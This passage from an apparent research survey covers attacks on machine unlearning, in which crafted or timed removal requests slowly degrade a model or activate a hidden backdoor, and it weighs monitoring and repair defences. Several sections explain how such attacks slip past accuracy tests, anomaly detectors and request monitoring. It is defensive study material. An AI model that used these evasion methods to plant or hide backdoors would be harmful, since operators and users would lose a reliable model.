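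For language models, the SAUP defence by Li and colleagues checks whether the requested entities overlap with protected ones. It inserts each entity's name into the same set of questions, records the model's representation of the name at every layer, and averages these representations over the questions. Raw representations all point in similar directions, so the check rescales them to remove the variation they share before comparing entities. It flags a pair if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9 in any layer.

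### Looking for patterns across requests

A requester who seems harmless after one request may seem less so after 50. An operator could monitor how quickly requests arrive, whether several accounts seem to belong to the same person, and whether too many requests concern one class or group. The main attack studies don't test such detectors.

The closest tested method is Chen and colleagues' defence for federated learning, which weakens unusually large updates. It compares participants within a training round but doesn't check for patterns in anyone's requests over time.

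An imbalance too small to notice in one month of requests can become clear over many months. In an invented example, an operator receives 200 requests a month, of which 10 per cent normally concern one class. The operator would therefore expect 20 requests for that class, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. If an attacker files five of the 200 requests, all for this class, the expected number rises to 24.5, only about one standard deviation above normal. Over ten months, the class would receive 245 requests instead of the expected 200. The standard deviation over that period is 13.4, so the excess is 3.4 standard deviations, which would be hard to dismiss as chance.

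This calculation assumes that honest requests are independent, which is often untrue. A news story could prompt many people to request the removal of similar data, and some groups may care more about privacy than others. The operator would need a history of honest requests to know what is normal, and an attacker who started early enough could influence that history.

Counting removal requests may not help much either. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, an attacker using a visible trigger needed to remove only 100 cancelling images to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier. A version of the attack aimed at a single input needed only 15.

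An attack that needs more requests may be able to hide among honest ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, tested an attacker who creates a backdoor by withdrawing genuine images, without planting anything. An attacker who owned 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images had to withdraw about 1,050 of them, or 2.1 per cent of the dataset. In a separate test with an attacker who owned 40 per cent of the data, the researchers mixed the malicious removals with random ones from other users. The trigger still worked about 75 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of the removals were honest. A rule that looked for one user dominating the requests could therefore miss the attack. (The operator processed these removals as one batch, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would hide in a long series.)

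An operator might detect an attacker who uses many accounts by looking for shared payment details, accounts opened at the same time, or nearly identical records. But family members may also share payment details, and a group of attackers who are strangers to each other may have none of these links. This monitoring also requires the operator to keep information about people who have asked it to delete their data.

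### Measuring the model against a fixed baseline

In this invented example, a model starts with an accuracy of 92 per cent. Each update lowers its true accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and the operator tests every version on 2,000 fresh cases. Because the cases vary by chance, each measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) = 0.0061, or 0.61 points

Comparing each version with the previous one reveals almost nothing about a slow decline. Both measurements contain random error, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.86 points, more than four times the 0.2-point loss the operator is looking for. For that loss to equal three standard errors, the operator would have to test each version on more than 330,000 cases.

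Comparing each version with the original works much better, because the losses add up while the random error stays about the same. Suppose the operator knows the original accuracy precisely and raises an alarm when measured accuracy falls more than three standard errors, or 1.82 points, below it. The expected loss is 1.8 points after nine updates and 2.0 after ten, so the alarm is expected at update 10.

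A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect the decline sooner because it also uses the evidence from earlier tests. Let zₜ be the measured loss since the original model after update t, divided by the standard error. The operator starts with S₀ = 0 and calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 5. The allowance of 0.5 stops small random losses from building up, and the zero prevents a run of good results from hiding a later decline. The table shows what happens if every measurement equals its expected value.

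| Update | Accuracy | Loss in standard errors | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 91.6% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 91.4% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 91.2% | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 91.0% | 1.65 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 90.8% | 1.98 | 4.09 |
| 7 | 90.6% | 2.31 | 5.90 |

The cumulative sum passes 5 at update 7, when the model has lost 1.4 points. Its advantage over the three-standard-error test is greater for slower attacks. If the model lost only 0.05 points per update, the cumulative sum would raise an alarm at update 17 and the three-standard-error test at update 37.

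Random error would make real alarms come earlier or later than this. It helps the three-standard-error test most, because each update gives that test another chance to raise an alarm. At a loss of 0.2 points per update, the test would raise an alarm by update 8 about two-thirds of the time, so the cumulative sum's real lead would be less than three updates.

If accuracy didn't change, the three-standard-error test would give a false alarm about once every 740 updates on average, and the cumulative sum about once every 930. An operator who updated a model once a day would wait more than two years between false alarms, while one who ran a separate update for each of 100 requests a day would get one every week or two.

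The baseline has to stay fixed. If the operator restarted the cumulative sum every five updates and used the latest model as the new baseline, the expected sum would never exceed 2.62. The model could lose 10 points over 50 updates, and any alarms would be due to chance. With a fixed baseline, an attacker can avoid a steady rise in the sum only by keeping the total loss below the allowance, which is about 0.3 points in this example.

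The operator can also reduce random error by testing two versions on the same cases. If an update makes six correct answers wrong and two wrong answers right among 2,000 cases, the net loss is 0.2 points. The standard error is only about 0.14 points because cases on which the two versions agree add no error. However, a fixed set of cases can become outdated, or an attacker may learn what is in it.

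### Separate tests for each group

Overall accuracy can hide harm to a small group, so the operator should also run these tests on each group separately. This requires more data from small groups. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the 2,000 test cases, its accuracy is estimated from only 100 cases. At 85 per cent accuracy the standard error is 3.6 points, so even a 10-point fall would not reach three standard errors. To measure this group's accuracy as precisely as the whole population's, the operator would need about 3,500 cases from it.

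Testing many groups also increases the number of false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a three-standard-error test for each, an operator would get a false alarm about once every 37 updates. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real harm. The same applies to separate tests for classes, languages or subjects.

### Ordinary drift

A model's measured accuracy can fall even if its parameters haven't changed. For example, customers may start asking about new products, or a camera may produce a different kind of image. The operator can separate this drift from the effects of unlearning by running the original model on the same fresh cases. If the current model falls from 92 to 89 per cent while the original falls from 92 to 91, drift probably accounts for about 1 point and the unlearning updates for about 2. The cumulative sum should track the difference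 in accuracy between the two models.

This comparison raises legal and practical problems because the original model is still influenced by data that people have asked the operator to remove. Keeping that model may defeat the purpose of some requests, even if only the monitoring team can use it. Liu and colleagues' survey also describes attacks that recover deleted data by comparing a model's outputs before and after unlearning, so a leak of the old version could be especially damaging.

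The original model may also be too high a standard, since even perfect retraining can't replace useful records that honest people withdraw. An operator could estimate this unavoidable loss and subtract it before calculating the sum, but an attacker could then hide some harm within the estimate's uncertainty.

### Harm that accuracy tests miss

A backdoor can grow stronger while accuracy stays the same. In one of the few experiments with both an attacker and gradual removals, Zhang and colleagues removed the cancelling records in ten stages, with full retraining. The table shows how often the trigger caused the attacker's chosen error.

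| Cancelling records removed | MNIST accuracy | MNIST trigger success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 4.8% | 86.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 98.8% | 16.8% | 87.0% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 58.9% | 86.9% | 40.2% |
| 90% | 98.7% | 81.3% | 86.9% | 57.9% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 93.9% | 87.0% | 77.7% |

No test of ordinary accuracy would have detected this attack, however many cases the operator used. Most of the harm came near the end of the removals. After half of them, the trigger worked only 5 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

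The operator could use tools designed to find backdoors, such as Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model assign the same label to many different images. Before the removals, Neural Cleanse gave the models an average anomaly score of 1.06, well below its alarm threshold of 2. A second tool had an AUROC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues expect such tools to become useful as the backdoor grows stronger, but the operator would have to run them after every request, which would take a lot of computation.

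Monitoring accuracy may not reveal an attack. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) tested an attacker who hides a faint trigger in some training images and later asks the operator to unlearn only unaltered ones. With the Fisher Forgetting unlearning method, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 data fell only from 70.8 to 70.2 per cent, while the trigger's success rate rose from 28.3 to 92.7 per cent. An unattacked model had 71.5 per cent accuracy after the same kind of unlearning. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detection method, failed to identify the attacker's target class in any of the runs.

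Some of the other unlearning methods did more visible damage. On Fashion-MNIST, one of them reduced accuracy on the retained data from 89.3 to 68.2 per cent, which an ordinary test would detect easily. Arazzi and colleagues believe that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose removal requests contain only clean data. But they tested defences against the poisoned training data, not filters on the requests, so this is more of an argument than a finding. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites their attack as a reason to doubt that auditing the submitted data is enough.

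### Finding the requests responsible

Once an alarm goes off, the operator can retrain a model on the retained data and compare it with the current one. The comparison shows how much of the decline comes from losing the data and how much comes from the unlearning method, so the operator knows what kind of problem to look for. It doesn't identify the requests responsible.

Retraining a large model can take a lot of computing. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early large language model, would take 34 days on 1,024 specialised processors. Training is also partly random, so the operator may need to retrain several models to distinguish a small decline from chance variation.

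The operator can test particular requests by replaying the log without them from a saved version of the model. Suppose 300 requests have reduced accuracy from 92 to 88 per cent, and a replay without 20 suspicious ones ends at 91 per cent. The operator should also try leaving out 20 requests at random, because fewer removals would probably do less damage anyway. If each request did the same harm, this would restore only about 0.3 points. The 3 points restored in the first replay would then be strong evidence that the suspicious requests caused most of the decline.

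Liu and colleagues' backdoor study shows why malicious removals should be compared with random ones. Their CIFAR-10 model started at 91.0 per cent accuracy. With first-order unlearning, accuracy fell to 87.1 per cent after the malicious removals and 89.3 per cent after the same number of random ones. So 1.7 points of the 3.9-point loss would probably have happened without any careful selection. With a second-order method, the two results were only 0.8 points apart.

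Each replay takes about as much computation as the updates it repeats. If the operator divided the 300 requests into 15 groups of 20 and replayed the log without each group in turn, it would perform 15 × 280 = 4,200 updates, or 14 times the original work. Starting each replay from the version saved just before the first omitted request would reduce the number of updates. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing 300 versions would require 4.2 terabytes.

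Interactions between requests make the results harder to interpret. If two similar requests do much more damage together than separately, omitting either one could restore most of the lost accuracy, so each would appear responsible for most of the loss. The operator should therefore also omit related requests together. With approximate methods, omitting an early request changes the model that all later requests act on, so the replay also measures those indirect effects.

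A more basic difficulty is that most replays require the removed data, which the operator may have been asked to delete. The operator could save only the parameter changes instead of the raw data, and try subtracting the suspicious ones. The result would be only approximate, because each later change depended on the model that the earlier ones had produced. The saved changes might also reveal something about the deleted records.

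### Detecting harm and proving intent

A successful replay can show that certain requests caused a decline, but it cannot show intent, because honest requests can do the same damage.

Some attacks leave better evidence of intent than others. An operator might find that someone had altered a submitted image in a way that ordinary compression wouldn't, or that a group of accounts had uploaded records with the same hidden trigger and later asked to remove only the records that cancelled it. If the data are genuine and the requests are lawful, the operator may have only circumstantial evidence, such as accounts that repeatedly test the model on one subject and then file requests that damage it. But a researcher or a worried customer might do much the same.

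## What can limit the damage while requests are still honoured?

Operators usually have to grant honest and hostile requests alike, but they can choose how to carry them out. They can avoid stacking one update on another, make each update less disruptive, block outputs instead of changing the model, or repair the model afterwards. Of these strategies, only retraining has been tested against a deliberate attacker over a series of updates, and the attacker still did a lot of damage by withdrawing useful data.

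| Strategy | Main cost | Harm it can limit | Tests with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid stacking updates | More computation, and keeping old data or an old model | Errors that build up between updates | Retraining only |
| Make updates gentler | Extra work per request, and less certain removal | The same errors, and damage from similar requests | None |
| Block outputs | The data's influence stays in the model | All damage to the parameters | None |
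| Repair the model | Further training, and keeping suitable data | Damage from the unlearning method | Single batches only |

### Avoiding stacked updates

*ICCU* describes updating a model after every request as impractical, and assumes that operators collect requests and process them in rounds. This isn't enough to prevent a slow decline if each round starts from the previous round's model. Ren and colleagues therefore suggest unlearning the whole accumulated forget set in each round.

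Collecting requests also makes a slow attack harder to hide. If 50 requests would each lower accuracy by 0.2 points, handling them together could cause a drop of up to 10 points, which an accuracy test would reveal before the operator released the new model. The attacker loses control of the order too. (Whether the law allows the wait is a separate question.)

Batching requests gives little protection against crafted data. In *Unlearn and Burn*, ten altered images were enough to ruin a classifier in one update. Going back to the original model also requires the operator to keep that model and all the data removed so far. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* assumes that the operator discards each record after removing it, which would rule this strategy out. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that unlearning a random 5 per cent of a forget set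 can work about as well as unlearning all of it. That would save computation, but the operator would still have to keep some of the data.

Working from the latest updated model can be better than starting from the original. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests a method that uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the model mislabels them. The researchers removed 5,000 training images in five sets of 1,000. Making new adversarial examples from the updated model after each set worked slightly better than making them all from the original model, probably because each update had shifted the boundaries between classes.

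Scheduled retraining needs only the retained data, and it removes the error accumulated from both honest and crafted requests. Suppose each approximate update widens the gap between the model and its retrained reference by 0.2 points. Retraining after every 50 requests limits the gap to 10 points, while retraining after every 10 limits it to 2 points but takes five times as much computation. An attacker who knew the schedule could file requests just after each retraining, making the damage last until the next one.

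*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) compares retraining with two approximate methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier, over eight requests to remove 1,000 images each. Retraining after every request took 9,854 seconds in total. The faster approximate method took 461 seconds, and the slower one took longer than retraining. By these figures, an operator who used the faster method for every request and retrained once at the end would need about 1,700 seconds. Retraining a large language model even once may be too expensive.

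A cheaper option is to train only a small final layer and leave the rest of the network fixed. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) does this with ridge regression, a linear method with an exact solution. For one input x and one output y, the solution is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

where λ is a penalty on large weights. Take the records (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), with λ = 1. The sums are Σxy = 29 and Σx² = 14, so w = 29/15, or 1.93. To remove the third record, the operator subtracts 21 from the first sum and 9 from the second, which gives w = 8/6, or 1.33. Training on the other two records gives the same answer, so no error builds up however many records leave.

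The researchers timed 200 single deletions in a row and, in another test, repeatedly removed 20 per cent of the data, choosing the records at random both times. The method is exact only if the fixed part of the network never learned from the deleted data. The operator must also check that each record was really in the training set, because subtracting an invented record would corrupt the sums.

### Making each update gentler

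*Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* combines a return to the original model with a small update. Its method, SAFE, computes the model after round t as

θₜ = θ₀ − η·gₜ/‖gₜ‖ − noise

where θ₀ is the original model and gₜ is a gradient that takes account of every request so far. Dividing gₜ by its own length makes the step exactly η long. Apart from the noise, the model is therefore no further from the original after 20 rounds than after one. The direction of the step balances a low loss on retained data against matching an estimate of what a retrained model would predict for the removed records.

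In the main tests, the researchers removed 400 random records in each of 20 rounds, with no attacker. On CIFAR-10, SAFE's test accuracy averaged 88.3 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for retraining. On three other image datasets the gap was between 0.3 and 1.2 points. These averages cover all the rounds, so they don't show whether accuracy was still falling at the end. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap was much larger on the retained training images than on the test images, with SAFE 49.6 per cent accurate on the retained images and retraining 75.6 per cent.

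SAFE took 2.6 seconds per request on CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the next fastest method's time. During unlearning, it needs the original model and the removed records, but not the retained data. The paper proves that the total excess loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T + V, up to a constant, where V is the sum of the distances between successive retrained models. An attacker who withdrew influential records would push those models further apart, which would weaken the guarantee.

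### FIT: filtering, routing and choosing layers

Xu and colleagues designed FIT for long series of removal requests to language models, including the rapid burst described earlier. They compare that burst to a denial-of-service attack on a website. Their threat model excludes people who intercept other users' requests, so it doesn't cover Zhao and colleagues' attack.

Xu and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3-8B declined sharply after 25 requests under plain gradient ascent, although a single removal had barely harmed it. They attribute the decline to overlapping requests, unstable updates and changes to too many parameters, and FIT has a separate remedy for each.

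The first remedy is to filter the requests. FIT splits each one into chunks of text and compares them with earlier requests. It unlearns any chunk that isn't similar to an earlier one. For a similar chunk, it measures the model's loss on the request with and without the chunk, and skips the chunk only if the loss barely changes. The second test matters because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but identify different people. When Xu and colleagues had another language model rate the skipped text for sensitivity, the averages ranged from 1.5 to 2 on a five-point scale, so the filter seems to skip mostly harmless text.

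Next, FIT chooses an unlearning method for each request based on an importance score, which is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the numbers that represent the input text. A high score means a small change to these numbers could change the loss a lot. For high scores, FIT uses a cautious method, NPO with a penalty for changing the model's answers on retained data. It uses ordinary NPO for medium scores and aggressive training on random labels for low ones.

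Finally, FIT temporarily sets each layer to zero and measures how much the loss on the request changes. It then updates only the 25 per cent of layers that matter most, which would be eight layers in a 32-layer model.

Xu and colleagues tested FIT on 600 invented texts containing personal information, imitation copyrighted material and harmful claims. They trained each model on all 600 and then removed 300 of them, one request at a time. Their utility score is

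1 − |R/R* − 1|

with a minimum of zero. R combines three measures of how well the model reproduces the retained texts, and R* is the same figure for a reference model trained only on those texts. If R* is 0.8, a model with R = 0.6 scores 0.75. The table shows utility for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
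| NPO with penalty | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| O3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

FIT lost a lot of utility between 60 and 120 requests and then levelled off, while ALKN kept declining. Xu and colleagues interpolated intermediate reference scores, so small differences between columns may not be meaningful.

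After 300 requests, the FIT model scored 65.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66.0 per cent for the reference model. An operator who ran only this test would have seen almost no damage. Among other models, Llama-2-7B kept a utility score of 0.98, but Qwen3-14B's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 74.3 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for its reference model.

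Choosing the method for each request mattered most. Llama-3-8B's final utility was 0.07 without that step, 0.48 without the choice of layers, and 0.63 without the filter. FIT used about half as much graphics memory as gradient ascent and less than a third as much as ALKN.

These are some of the longest tests on language models, but Xu and colleagues fixed the series of requests in advance, so no attacker chose them. The filter should help against a burst of near-identical requests. An attacker may be able to exploit how the method is chosen, because texts with low importance scores receive the most aggressive treatment. Used alone, random labels reduced Llama-3-8B's utility to 0.01 by the 60th request. An attacker could submit many varied texts with low scores, perhaps using a similar model to find them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

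Gentle updates can also fail to keep data forgotten. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, removed classes of images from a CIFAR-100 classifier in three rounds. With one older method, accuracy on the first removed classes fell to 16 per cent, then rose to 69 per cent after the second round. Their method, SAFER, trains the model to score the removed label below at least one alternative and to keep the retained classes compact and well separated. The model ended with 77.3 per cent accuracy on the retained classes, the same level as retraining, and recognised none of the classes removed in earlier rounds. The test covered only three rounds and included no attacker.

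Even an unlearning method that does little damage overall can do more damage to material related to the requested subject. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) made three language models unlearn four topics in turn. The best method lowered performance by 1 to 3 per cent on retained material, but by 2.7 to 9.4 per cent on the material closest in meaning to what it removed.

### Blocking answers instead of changing the model

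*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and refuses prompts that concern removed information. Before deployment, it trains a smaller model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, so that questions with the same meaning get similar lists. The training data include near misses, which use similar words but ask something different.

The system converts each removal request into numbers and adds them to a list. It compares each new prompt with every entry. If the closest match passes a threshold, the user receives a refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise, the language model answers normally.

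The researchers tested four sets of questions, each over three to ten rounds of removal requests. For TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, they reworded the removed questions so that the system couldn't rely on exact matches. The table shows the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers after the third round.

| Method | Removed authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
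|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.913 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| NPO | 0.065 | 0.815 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| CURaTE | 0.043 | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.913 |

Processing a round of requests took 0.04 seconds in the test with ten rounds, compared with about three to five and a half minutes for methods that trained the model or an add-on module. Checking a prompt took another 0.01 seconds.

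Across the four benchmarks, the filter still missed about 7 per cent of the prompts it should have refused, and about 10 per cent of its refusals were wrong. It performed worst on near misses. In a test about false information, after the first round the overlap on these questions was 12 per cent lower than the original model's, and after the third it was 15 per cent lower.

CURaTE protects the parameters from every kind of removal request, but an attacker might degrade the service by filling the list. Suppose each entry wrongly blocks one ordinary prompt in 100,000, independently of the others. Then n entries block a share of

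1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

or about 10 per cent of ordinary prompts after 10,000 entries and 63 per cent after 100,000. Real entries would overlap, so the true share would probably be lower unless the attacker chose them carefully. This damage would be much easier to reverse than damage to the parameters, because the operator could delete or narrow the entries responsible. The operator could also check each new entry against a fixed set of ordinary prompts before using it.

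Bae and colleagues didn't test attempts to trick the filter, and they point out that real systems might receive thousands or millions of requests.

The main objection is that the data still influence the model. Anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without the filter, and the list contains information about what people wanted removed. Filtering also suits some systems better than others. A chatbot can refuse to discuss a person, but in a credit model that person's record may slightly affect every score given to other people, so there is no particular answer to block.

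Bae and colleagues reply that the goal should be to stop the model from revealing the information, quickly and without losing other knowledge. Ren and colleagues agree that this may be enough for many commercial uses, though they think privacy law may demand stronger guarantees. They also argue that gradient ascent often doesn't remove knowledge either, but trains the model to respond as if it lacked that knowledge when a prompt involves the forbidden subject. If so, some operators who change the parameters risk a slow decline for little more benefit than a filter would provide. This argument doesn't apply to retraining, which does remove the data's influence.

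### Repairing the model afterwards

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* proposes "healing" a model with spare data. The operator holds back some real records before training. When someone asks for a record to be removed, the operator makes the model unlearn it, finds the most similar spare record and trains the model on that record along with the retained training data. Each spare record can be used only once.

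In the first test, the researchers held back 30 per cent of the training data and removed 25 images from a single class. On CIFAR-10, the model started at 91.5 per cent accuracy, and retraining without the images gave 91.0 per cent. Fisher unlearning, which adds noise to the parameters, reduced accuracy to 66.8 per cent, and three passes of repair raised it to 91.4 per cent. A method based on influence functions reduced accuracy to 80.3 per cent, and repair raised it to 91.2 per cent.

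The spares contributed little to this recovery. In the second CIFAR-10 case, training on the retained data alone gave the best result. Across three datasets and two unlearning methods, adding similar spares gave the best result after the longer repair in four of the six cases, mostly by small margins.

A harder test on MNIST more closely resembled an attack. The researchers removed the 25 images with the "worst" logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Retraining without these images gave 98.7 per cent accuracy, so losing the data did almost no harm. The table shows accuracy under the two approximate methods.

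| Method and length of repair | Before repair | Repaired with similar spares | Repaired with random spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, 1 pass | 78.2% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Fisher, 5 passes | 78.2% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Influence, 1 pass | 11.7% | 74.7% | 65.7% |
| Influence, 5 passes | 11.7% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

Repair worked well after Fisher unlearning, but after the influence method it left the model at least 6 points below a retrained one. Random spares did better than similar ones after five passes. The results varied a lot between runs before repair, so this comparison is weak evidence about which spares to use.

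Frequent repair would take a lot of computation. The original CIFAR-10 model took five passes through the training data, and the longer repair took three. Instead of repairing the model after every request, an operator might do better to collect several requests and retrain. An attacker could also use up the spares, especially for rare kinds of record. The experiment removed only one batch, so it doesn't show how well repair would work after hundreds of requests.

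SAUP, the defence by Li and colleagues, has been tested more directly against a deliberate attacker than any other repair method, though it also revived some of the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues assume that the operator must honour every legitimate request.

### Replacing withdrawn data

Avoiding stacked updates, making updates gentler and repairing the model can all bring it closer to a retrained model. But even perfect versions of these methods wouldn't recover what the model loses when genuine data are removed, and retraining didn't protect the classifier from Cianfarani and Cohen's strongest attacker. FIT's utility score wouldn't show this kind of harm, because it compares the model with a reference that also lacks the removed data.

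Output filters avoid the loss only because they leave the data's influence in place. Healing can bring in similar records, but the operator already had those and could have trained on them earlier. If an attacker has deleted every record from a small group, as in the knapsack example, neither further training on other groups nor a reserve with no records from that group would help. The operator would have to collect new data, and the people who supplied it could later ask for it to be removed too.

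## How exposed are systems in use today?

The large AI companies probably have little exposure to attacks through approximate unlearning, because those attacks work only if the operator changes a trained model in response to removal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic describe deleting stored chats, leaving data out of later training, and dealing with personal details that appear in answers, but neither describes changing a model's parameters each time someone asks. Banks, hospitals and other organisations that train their own models may change them on request.

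### What companies do with removal requests

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when someone deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days and doesn't train future models on it. Deletion doesn't affect models already trained on the chat or training runs already under way, so an attacker who deleted a thousand chats would not change the current model.

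OpenAI has a separate procedure for personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers. According to *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the company asks for links to the relevant chats, reasons for the removal and proof of identity. It then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as whether the person has a public role and how old the information is. If it agrees to the request, it prevents the details from appearing in ChatGPT's responses.

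OpenAI doesn't explain how it carries out removal requests. A filter would leave the model's parameters unchanged, but if the company fine-tuned the model on each batch of granted requests, a long series of batches could gradually degrade it. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* mentions removing personal data "from model outputs", which fits a filter better but doesn't rule out fine-tuning.

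Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) offers similar options for its Gemini assistant. The table compares the three companies.

| Company | Stored chats | Later training | Personal details in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deletes cleared chats within 30 days, with exceptions | Users can opt out | Considers requests to keep them out |
| Anthropic | Removes deleted chats from storage within 30 days, with exceptions | Leaves out deleted chats | Considers each complaint individually |
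| Google | Lets users delete chats, but keeps those seen by human reviewers for up to three years | Users can opt out for future chats | Accepts requests to correct inaccurate details |

OpenAI may keep a deleted chat if it has already separated the chat from the user's account or needs it for security or legal reasons, but such exceptions matter more for privacy than for this attack.

Mistral and Meta offer comparable controls. Mistral's *How can I exercise my GDPR rights?* covers deleting a user's account and the personal data the company stores, and its *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* explains how to keep chats out of training. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains that registered Facebook and Instagram users can object at any time to Meta training AI on their public data. Redact,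 a privacy software vendor, found that Meta's form for information it gets from third parties lets people report personal details in an AI response but not delete the underlying data.

When training text comes from the web, an operator may struggle to find the records a person wants removed. Anthropic, for example, doesn't link the personal data in its training material to particular people, which limits its ability to find one person's data on request. Most unlearning methods need a forget set, the collection of records to be removed, and an operator can't assemble one without finding those records.

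### Why changing the model is still impractical

Cianfarani and Cohen consider unlearning methods not yet suitable for large-scale use. They start their study of requesters by supposing that people "may one day" be able to have their data deleted from a deployed model's parameters.

The number of deletion requests is one reason for caution. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 worldwide in 2024, or about 2,050 a day. The total doesn't separate requests about a model's answers from those about accounts or chats. If each request had led to its own update, OpenAI would have updated its model about every 42 seconds. At that rate, the 300 requests in Xu and colleagues' test, one of the longest on language models, would arrive in about three and a half hours. A model that lost 1 per cent of its remaining utility with each update would lose half its original utility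 in under 50 minutes.

Unlearning may also fail to remove the information. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which a model appeared to have forgotten something when given standard tests, but not when given different questions and strategic prompts. A company that relied on an unlearning method with this flaw could damage its model and still fail to protect the person who requested the removal.

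Once a model's parameters are published, the developer can't update the copies that other people have downloaded. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, a company lets people try a model and request deletions, then processes all the requests together before publishing the parameters. Bob sees no sign of his personal information during the trial, so he doesn't request a deletion, but the final model reproduces it, and by then he has no remedy. The same arrangement would stop an attacker from degrading the published model with later requests. The attacker could influence it only through that one batch, and couldn't see the effect of one deletion before choosing the next.

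### Attacks through the next model

Deleting chats can still affect a company's next model, since that model will be trained without them. But, as with batched requests, all the deletions since the last training run take effect together, and the company can test the new model before releasing it.

An attacker could still plant harmful chats along with others that cancel their effect, then delete the cancelling ones before the next training run. But the attacker could have produced the same new model without ever contributing the cancelling chats. Deleting them adds little to ordinary data poisoning, except that the company sees no sign of the attack in the current model.

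Withdrawing useful chats would probably do even less damage. Cianfarani and Cohen's strongest requester had to delete more than a third of an image classifier's training data to do serious damage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, data from partners, material from users and hired trainers, and synthetic data among its sources. A group of users who deleted their own chats would remove only part of one of these sources.

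Models trained on less data have less protection. If a lender trains a credit model on 20,000 customers and retrains it every month, 200 customers acting together supply 1 per cent of its data. If they all belong to one small group and ask for their data to be removed, they could make the next model noticeably worse for that group, even if the lender retrains it perfectly.

### The warning about federated systems

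The clearest public warning about slow degradation concerns federated learning. In *Does ‘federated unlearning’ in AI improve data privacy*, Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026) describe how a participant could gradually make a model less reliable through repeated removal requests, or bias a financial risk model by removing particular contributions at key moments.

These systems do have some of the features an attacker would need. They often use approximate removal to avoid retraining, and the central server can't inspect the participants' data. Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald add that few safeguards exist for checking whether a request is legitimate. They recommend verifying where requests come from, looking for repeated or suspicious ones, and tracking how the model changes after each removal.

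It is less clear how many organisations are exposed. The article opens by saying that organisations around the world are increasingly adopting federated unlearning, but it then describes training a model without centralising sensitive data, which fits federated learning. Near the end, it predicts that federated unlearning "will likely become part of this landscape". It doesn't name an organisation that uses federated unlearning.

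Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald published the warning in The Conversation on 13 April 2026. They call the slow-degradation scenario hypothetical and give no example of a real attack. The attacks in the earlier sections were experiments. The absence of real examples in these sources is only weak evidence that nobody has tried a slow attack on a working system. A successful one would look like ordinary decline, and an operator who recognised it might not want to publicise it.

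### When an operator can refuse

Some attacks on unlearning depend on the operator having to comply with deletion requests. Li and colleagues, for instance, assume that it must honour every legitimate one. But companies do refuse some requests. In 2024, OpenAI denied 12,728 deletion requests, or 1.7 per cent of those it received, and completed the rest at least in part. The only reason it mentions for denying a request is that it may be unable to verify the account, and there is no sign in the figures that it refused requests to protect a model.

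How easily an operator can refuse depends on the kind of data:

- An operator can turn down a request to remove invented data, because it doesn't hold them. OpenAI lists requests that don't relate to personal information it processes among those it may be unable to fulfil.
- Data planted through fake accounts describe nobody real, so no one has a right to their erasure. The operator still has to discover that the accounts are fake.
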